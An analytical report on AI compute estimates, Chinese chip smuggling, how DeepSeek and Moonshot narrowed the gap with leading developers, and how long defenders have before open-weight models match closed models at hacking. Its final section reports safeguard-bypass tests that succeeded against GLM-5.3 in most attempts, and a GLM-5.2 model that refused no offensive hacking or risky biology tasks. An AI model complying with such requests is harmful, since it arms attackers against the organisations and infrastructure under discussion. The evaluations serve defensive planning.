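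Suppose Anthropic had used two-thirds of its chips for research at the end of 2025 and OpenAI half. Anthropic would have had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI about 870,000. OpenAI's lead would shrink from 550,000 across all chips to 80,000 for research, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either company's total. The comparison is rough because it applies a 2026 share of spending to 2025 chips, but it suggests that the totals overstate OpenAI's advantage in research.

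A developer's chip total also depends partly on which chips are counted as its own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch AI probably leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to a quarter. Anthropic's total includes the equivalent chips at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for them.

### China's missing chips

Epoch AI has not yet published such estimates for DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. It says this is because it knows the American industry better. It has only a national total for China, which has changed as the evidence has improved.

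In early April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips. Later that month Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI added the smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

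The smuggling estimate combines two approaches. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this count for false or overstated allegations and scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000. The second approach multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how many smugglers go undetected. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

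Including smuggled chips, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 9% of all those sold. An October 2026 estimate from customs records, which also counts chips made in China, is about 10%. China therefore had only slightly more AI compute within its borders than OpenAI alone used, and many companies had to share it.

That total may overstate the contribution of Huawei's chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute during 2025, but only as measured by rated speed, which the chips may not reach in real work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Huawei's supply that year as prone to defects and scattered among many developers, which makes a very large training run harder. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

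The larger gap is that neither the ownership data nor the smuggling estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from an upper limit of roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, the total that cloud companies worldwide could rent to anyone. That is almost five times China's domestic total, so it barely narrows the range of what Chinese developers might be using. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know the true figure unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. A low domestic total is therefore weak evidence that a particular Chinese developer is short of compute.

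A secret state project would be even harder to find. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together, so its national total might include chips in a military laboratory without anyone being able to distinguish them. Such a project would have no investors to brief or revenue to report, so analysts would have to rely on chip sales, customs records and satellite images. Those could reveal a site on the scale of Colossus, but much less likely a few thousand chips in an ordinary data centre.

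## How DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the leaders, and who could be next

A developer can come close to the leaders with a fraction of their chips. DeepSeek did so in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. On 27 January investors sold off technology shares (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*), and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that day (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries".

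### What was visible before the shock

DeepSeek had given plenty of notice. In mid-2024 its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reported that on 20 November DeepSeek opened a preview of R1 to the public, said it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and promised open models. OpenAI had released o1-preview only ten weeks earlier. In a forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one user wrote that they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think.

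On 26 December DeepSeek released V3, whose base version it used to build R1. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million in its technical report. Willison called that figure by far the most interesting detail, and investors reacted a month later.

Specialists were less surprised. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that they had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. It beat R1 on the three tests for which Google gave results, but got none of the attention. Institutional Investor called DeepSeek an "open secret" and blamed the surprise partly on an assumption that the American lead was insurmountable. Few investors or officials had been looking for a Chinese rival.

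### What the $6 million paid for

The $5.576 million was the price of renting the chips for V3's official training run, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, but many people took it for the full cost of DeepSeek's achievement. DeepSeek published separate figures for R1 in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Chip-hours (Nvidia H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
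|---|---|---|
| V3, official training run | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek's V3 report stated that its $6 million cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that the experiments alone took two to four times as much compute as the official training run, and that a year of running the company cost closer to $500 million. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and compared the $6 million to one line in a bill of materials.

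A fair comparison is between one training run and another. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times cheaper as comparisons with American companies' total budgets seemed to imply.

Some sceptics were also wrong. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's compute because the number would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later published a figure of 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. DeepSeek said 512 chips did nearly all the work in under twelve days. The total excludes trials on a smaller model, and nobody outside the company has audited it.

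Investors also wrongly concluded that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, and sold Nvidia shares. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* predicted that demand would keep growing because more projects could afford to start. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to claim R1 had proved US export controls useless, because real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023.

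### Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026

The Chinese models of 2026 were much more useful than R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis study, says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and office tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the leaders on budgets that were small by American standards. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

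In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded the week after K3's announcement, Lambert and Brand discuss how Chinese developers kept up. They had visited several of these companies in April, and they describe research teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on making one model good. The companies have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use more of their chips for research. The companies had also begun to buy training data and practice tasks from outside suppliers.

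Lambert also thinks Chinese developers had gained access to far more chips in the previous six to nine months, including smuggled chips and chips in countries such as Malaysia. If so, better use of scarce hardware explains only part of their progress. Moonshot has published too little about its compute for anyone to tell how much each cause contributed.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

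In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete with them. Such a developer can invent better algorithms, copy the leaders' inventions, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each option narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leaders. If a new algorithm makes everyone's training twice as efficient, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

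#### Better algorithms

DeepSeek's inventions are the best evidence that a follower can innovate. One of them, multi-head latent attention, lets a model keep track of a conversation with about 93% less memory, which makes the model cheaper to run.

Another is the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program checks which are right. Each answer then receives a score relative to the rest of its group:

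A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the reward, which in a simplified version is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. GRPO removes the need for a second model, usually about as large as the first, which the older standard method uses to evaluate the answers. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

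A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to look for such savings, and a failed experiment wastes less on a small training run than on a huge one. But Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate faster overall. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some inventions save more on larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, which developed modern language models and reasoning models, both had plenty of compute. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

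DeepSeek also published its methods, so the leaders could use them. Patel and colleagues expected Western developers to copy any improvement almost immediately. Better algorithms can therefore bring a follower closer to the leaders, but not for long unless the follower keeps them secret.

#### Copied innovations

Developers behind the leaders can learn from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from knowing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth as much compute to train as o1.

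Epoch AI nevertheless expects copying to leave most of a tenfold gap open. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they still need many experiments to find out what works. Ideas and staff also move from followers to leaders.

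This last argument seems weaker than the others. Leaders make more of the discoveries first, so followers have more to copy and can skip some of the dead ends. Lambert reports that a Moonshot engineer said the company's costs were low partly because it was trying to catch up, not push the frontier. Followers lose this advantage once they catch up.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and removes the bad answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to produce the same text.

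Guo and colleagues tested this with R1 as the teacher. They trained smaller open-weight Qwen models of several sizes, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 800,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
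|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
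| GPT-4o, May 2024 | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but came within eight points of it on AIME. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, though, so the two models differ much less in how much computation they need to generate one. Distillation also beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME when the researchers applied each to the same 32-billion-parameter model, even though they ran the reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

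The benefits can be uneven. The smallest student model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse than GPT-4o in science and programming. A follower that advertises only its mathematics scores can therefore seem closer to the leaders than it is.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a wide range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one part of its training method. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

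Distillation is more useful for catching up with a leader than for overtaking it. Every student in the table scored below its teacher on every test, and a teacher's answers can't include solutions to problems the teacher can't solve. To surpass its teacher, a student needs another source of training, such as its own reinforcement learning. The follower also has to wait until it can use the stronger model, and a leader can keep that model to itself, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview.

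Analysts disagree about whether distillation is becoming more important. Lambert thinks it matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The technology writer Ben Thompson argues the opposite, suggesting that Chinese developers use the best American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replies that a large training run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them this way would be extremely slow and expensive. He adds that researchers have often failed to improve a student model by switching to a stronger teacher, and nobody fully understands why. He estimates that distillation gains followers a few months in particular fields.

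DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though it acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that predated o1, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs. After this training, the model solved 22.3% of AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. The experiment shows that reasoning can improve without a stronger teacher, but it does not show what DeepSeek used to train R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed Guo and colleagues' paper for *Nature*, said he could not be completely certain that DeepSeek hadn't copied, but that other groups' results suggested it had no need to.

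### Converting a compute gap into months

Epoch AI concluded that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the very front. That is compatible with a lag of only a few months, because training keeps getting more efficient. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e each year, a follower that is short of compute by a factor of g can match the leaders' present model after

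12 × ln(g) / ln(e) months

Patel and colleagues cite estimates that e is about 4, and report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it could be 10. The table starts from a tenfold gap and shows what happens if distillation cuts the follower's needs to a third or a fifth.

| Saving from distillation | Remaining gap | Wait if e = 4 | Wait if e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 times | 20 months | 12 months |
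| threefold | 3.3 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| fivefold | 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |

This rough calculation leaves out growth in the follower's own compute, which would shorten the wait. But it shows how Chinese developers with much less compute could trail by seven months, the average lag Epoch AI measures, and still never take the lead. Distillation on this scale would be enough to explain a lag of months instead of a year or two.

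### SemiAnalysis's cycles

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag behind the leading company grows and shrinks rather than staying steady. In their view, a company jumps ahead by inventing a new kind of model, then the others work out how it did so and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own set of four tests, and measure how long open-weight models took in each era to match an early closed one.

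| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues call the halving from one era to the next remarkably consistent, but three eras give only two steps, and with GLM-5.2's six months the second step is a drop of about 30%, not half. The analysts also chose the tests and the start of each era after they knew how events had turned out. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work.

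Longer safety testing at the American companies doesn't explain why the gap is closing faster. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training it, while Anthropic's delay between Mythos and Fable 5 was about 114 days.

SemiAnalysis's shorter catch-up cycles are compatible with the roughly constant lag on Epoch AI's index, because SemiAnalysis counts only the time until a follower matches an early model of the era. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview. Followers did catch up faster on these tests, but the leaders also released models more often, every 51 days on average compared with every 213 days in the first era.

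Early in the reasoning era, small amounts of reinforcement learning brought large gains, which helped DeepSeek catch up quickly. On this theory, a lag measured when everyone understands the current methods may be a poor guide for forecasting the lag after the next invention.

### How the forecasts turned out

Kimi K3 and its successor soon tested several claims about the gap between American and Chinese AI developers. Epoch AI wrote on 7 April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, and might grow as American companies finished huge data centres. A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated that American AI was three to six months ahead, The Edge Singapore reported.

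On 5 May Amodei told a financial industry audience that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind", according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* makes clear that he was talking about how long companies had to fix their software before Chinese models matched Mythos. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* uses the two events to show how quickly an American lead can shrink.

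| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI: followers with a tenth of the compute probably can't lead | held so far, since no Chinese model has ranked first |
| Epoch AI: the gap is unlikely to narrow much | too early to settle, but the average open-weight lag was 4 months in 2026, up from 3 |
| Bessent: three to six months | close to K3's lag behind public models |
| Amodei: six to 12 months, for hacking ability | not refuted by K3, and the period runs until May 2027 |
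| Amodei: six to 12 months, if applied to general ability | too long for K3, which lagged public models by about five months |

K3 was a poor test of Amodei's forecast because it was far behind the leaders at cyberattacks. By October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind at cyberattacks, at the low end of his range. Amodei also knew about models that outsiders couldn't use. Moonshot reached roughly the same general level as Mythos Preview eight months after Anthropic first used that model internally, which fits his range.

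His guess about American rivals was less accurate. According to Fortune, he put them one to three months behind Anthropic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had followed Mythos Preview by 16 days and also beat the British government's trend for cyber ability.

K3 doesn't settle Epoch AI's main argument either. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute, K3 suggests that followers can save more compute than Epoch AI thought. If it had a third, K3 is roughly what Epoch AI would have expected. By contrast, the forecasts that followers would fall further behind clearly failed. Lambert had thought rising training costs would widen the gap, but admitted in July that it seemed to be narrowing. Patel and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that matching the leaders' reasoning models would take longer and longer, but SemiAnalysis's own figures for the next era don't support that.

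### Signs that a developer may join the leaders

These cases suggest five things to look for. The last column shows what an observer could have learned about DeepSeek around the end of 2024, mostly from Patel and colleagues.

| Sign | Why it matters | DeepSeek around the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use or on order | limits the number of experiments and the size of training runs | about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, with more on order |
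| Money | pays for failures and repeated attempts | a hedge fund, High-Flyer, as backer |
| Experienced staff | know what works at large scale | about 150 employees, many of them recent graduates |
| Speed of improvement | shows whether the developer can turn its resources into better models | V2, the R1 preview and V3 within about seven months |
| Access to stronger models | provides training data and a target | public access to OpenAI's models, but only summaries of o1's reasoning |

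The clearest warning that DeepSeek and Moonshot would come close to the leaders was how fast they improved. Judging them by their staff's experience would have been misleading, because DeepSeek hired for ability and curiosity and paid little attention to credentials, and Moonshot had a young team. Hiring people who have already worked at a leading developer may save a newcomer time, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

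#### Meta

Meta has more resources than any other company outside the top group. Its main AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and it recruited heavily from rivals. But its money and chips have so far been poor predictors of how good its models are. Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek's V3, which beat it five months later. In 2025, Llama 4 Maverick disappointed, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning a larger version, Behemoth. Meta could still rise quickly if its new team succeeds.

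#### xAI

xAI has had a similar problem, as Grok 4's costly training run showed. Its parent, SpaceX, has also rented the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. A company that expected to need every chip for its next model would be unlikely to do that. On the other hand, xAI can build data centres fast and has a rich parent, so an efficient new model would be a reason to reconsider.

#### Amazon

Amazon owns a large share of the world's AI chips, but it supplies many of them to Anthropic. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, about six months behind the best closed models, which surprised some experts. In July, Lambert guessed that an American company would join the top group of open-weight developers by late November, but named Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection as the most likely candidates. Amazon has the money and chips to go further, and the next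 Ergo will show whether it is also improving fast enough.

#### Z.ai

Of these candidates, Z.ai has the best record of improvement and the weakest known resources. It releases a new model every month or two, each better than the last, and Lambert and Brand placed it with Moonshot at the top of the open-weight field in July. Its shares trade publicly, so it can raise money that way. Its main obstacle is compute, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap between China and the United States may be widening. Z.ai seems the most likely of the five to stay within a few months of the leaders, but it would probably need far more chips to reach first place.

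#### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has experienced staff. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 with about a trillion parameters and scores that Lambert calls decent but not frontier. The company designed it for customers to adapt to their own tasks, so it may not be trying to build the most capable model. We also can't tell from one release how fast the company is improving, and would need two or three more before calling it a likely successor.

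A secret state project would be much harder to assess. Amodei (2026) writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that his main concern is an authoritarian government building more powerful models than the United States, whether or not it releases them. If the project released nothing, outsiders could not measure how fast its models were improving. They could still track chips and watch for well-known researchers who stop publishing.

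## How long defenders have before open models catch up, shown on GLM-5.2

When open-weight models reach a level of hacking ability that only closed models had before, anyone with enough hardware can use it, and no developer can monitor or refuse their requests. Defenders need to repair their systems within the warning period, which is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it reaches models that attackers can use freely.

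UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that defenders had recently had four to seven months before open-weight models caught up. GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, performed about as well as the best closed models released that long before it.

### UK AISI's tests

The institute gave each model 70 short tasks that test single skills, such as finding flaws in software or analysing an unfamiliar program. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

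The models also attacked the undefended 32-step simulation of a company network that the British and American agencies used to test Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
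| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | none (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 months |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with the February models at all four levels of difficulty. The expert level has only eight tasks, so one task can change a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points. But each open-weight model matched the same closed models when the institute used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

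On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. This matters to defenders because attackers might make up for poor planning with better supporting software, without waiting for a new model.

V4 Pro's result on the network falls outside the headline range of four to seven months. The model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release. But the warning period depends on the best open-weight model, so GLM-5.2's results are the ones to plan around.

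The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices:

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 |

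An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A lag measured in months doesn't reflect this price difference. A model that is half a year behind but costs a fraction as much can be more useful than the best model to someone attacking thousands of weak targets.

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one, because AISI has far fewer networks than short tasks to test models on.

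The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Those tests were internal, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing is real.

### Why Epoch AI found a longer gap

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for a newer model. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

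The choice of tests could explain the whole difference. AISI's two kinds of test gave estimates of the same model's lag that differed by almost three months. An evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi 2.5, described in Lawfare, also found uneven results. Kimi was competitive with closed models about two months older on structured security tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws.

The lag also depends on when closed models are released, as it did for Kimi K3. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was late January or February 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. A model released in late August that just matched Mythos Preview would have a lag of less than five months. If it fell just short, the closest match would be a closed model from February or March, and the lag would be about six months or more.

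Anthropic's own researchers placed GLM-5.3 closer to the leaders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", since GLM-5.3 could also build complete working exploits without human help. That claim is about what the model can do, so it can be true even if GLM-5.3 does it less reliably than Mythos Preview. A defender who must pick one number should plan for about four months, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

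### From a lag to months of exposure

Suppose a capability appears in a closed model in month 0, open-weight models match it in month 6, and defenders need nine months to repair their systems. If they start at once, they finish in month 9 and are exposed for three months. In general:

months exposed = month defenders start + months of repair − month open models arrive

If the result is negative, the defenders finish in time. The table changes one number at a time.

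| Case | Start | Repairs take | Open models arrive | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Defenders wait until the closed model goes on sale | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| The closed model speeds up repairs | 0 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Open models arrive sooner | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Open models arrive later | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Restricted early access lets some defenders start in month 0 with the best tool available. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview two months before the public could buy a comparable model and nearly five months before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

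After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker still has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of updates. A partner programme does little to help a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update.

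Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the delay before users receive the update the "patch gap". GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits during that gap for only about $1,000 each in computing costs. As defenders find more flaws with AI, they will open more of these gaps unless software makers also deliver updates faster.

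The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model before month 6. Anyone who steals its weights or buys access through an illegal reseller doesn't need to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

### When closed models jump ahead

A past lag is a poor forecast after a sudden gain in capability. Suppose closed and open-weight models both gain one point a month on a scale of hacking ability, with the open-weight models five points behind. The open-weight models will match today's best closed model in five months. If a developer now releases a closed model seven points better than that one, the open-weight models will need 12 months to reach it. The measured lag on the day of the release is still five months, because it is the time since closed models passed the level that open-weight models have now.

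In July AISI gave a similar warning about its own result. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains the institute had seen. The study could not show whether open-weight models would repeat those gains as quickly.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in early November. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the warning period for Mythos Preview's abilities was at most seven months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

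By then, closed models had jumped again. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI built to follow good security practice, without planting flaws for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, from September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of $168.

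No security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, but it does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The NCSC expects comparable ability to reach open-weight models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. That lag would end between January and early March 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, or between mid-March and mid-May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's. Zero Energy took five months to build and was solved on its first use, so testers also have trouble keeping ahead of the models. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)" and to take offline any that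 they can't update or monitor.

### Toner's case for adaptation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this approach would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

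Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, so a policy aimed at it can concentrate on a few huge data centres. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, and it gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has reached it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier's performance within a year. Toner imagines a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

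She suggests treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, she recommends training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. Many of these measures need no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case and divided such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

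Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by placing limited delays on the spread of new capabilities and by forecasting them earlier. In the calculation above, a delay means open models arrive in a later month. A good forecast lets defenders start before month 0, which restricted access cannot do.

A warning period of four to seven months is long enough to install updates and take old systems off the internet, but probably too short to retrain the staff of every water company and power station. Toner acknowledges that the warning period may be too short, or the repairs too hard, to prevent enormous damage. She also notes that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no warning. She still prefers adaptation to indefinite restriction because she thinks the restrictions would fail anyway.

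### Should developers hold back open weights?

Toner supports short delays, which puts her closer to many advocates of restriction than the title of her essay implies. By her account, many of them want to delay open releases by a year or two. They have good reason to worry about such releases. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But the non-profit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about the previous model, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

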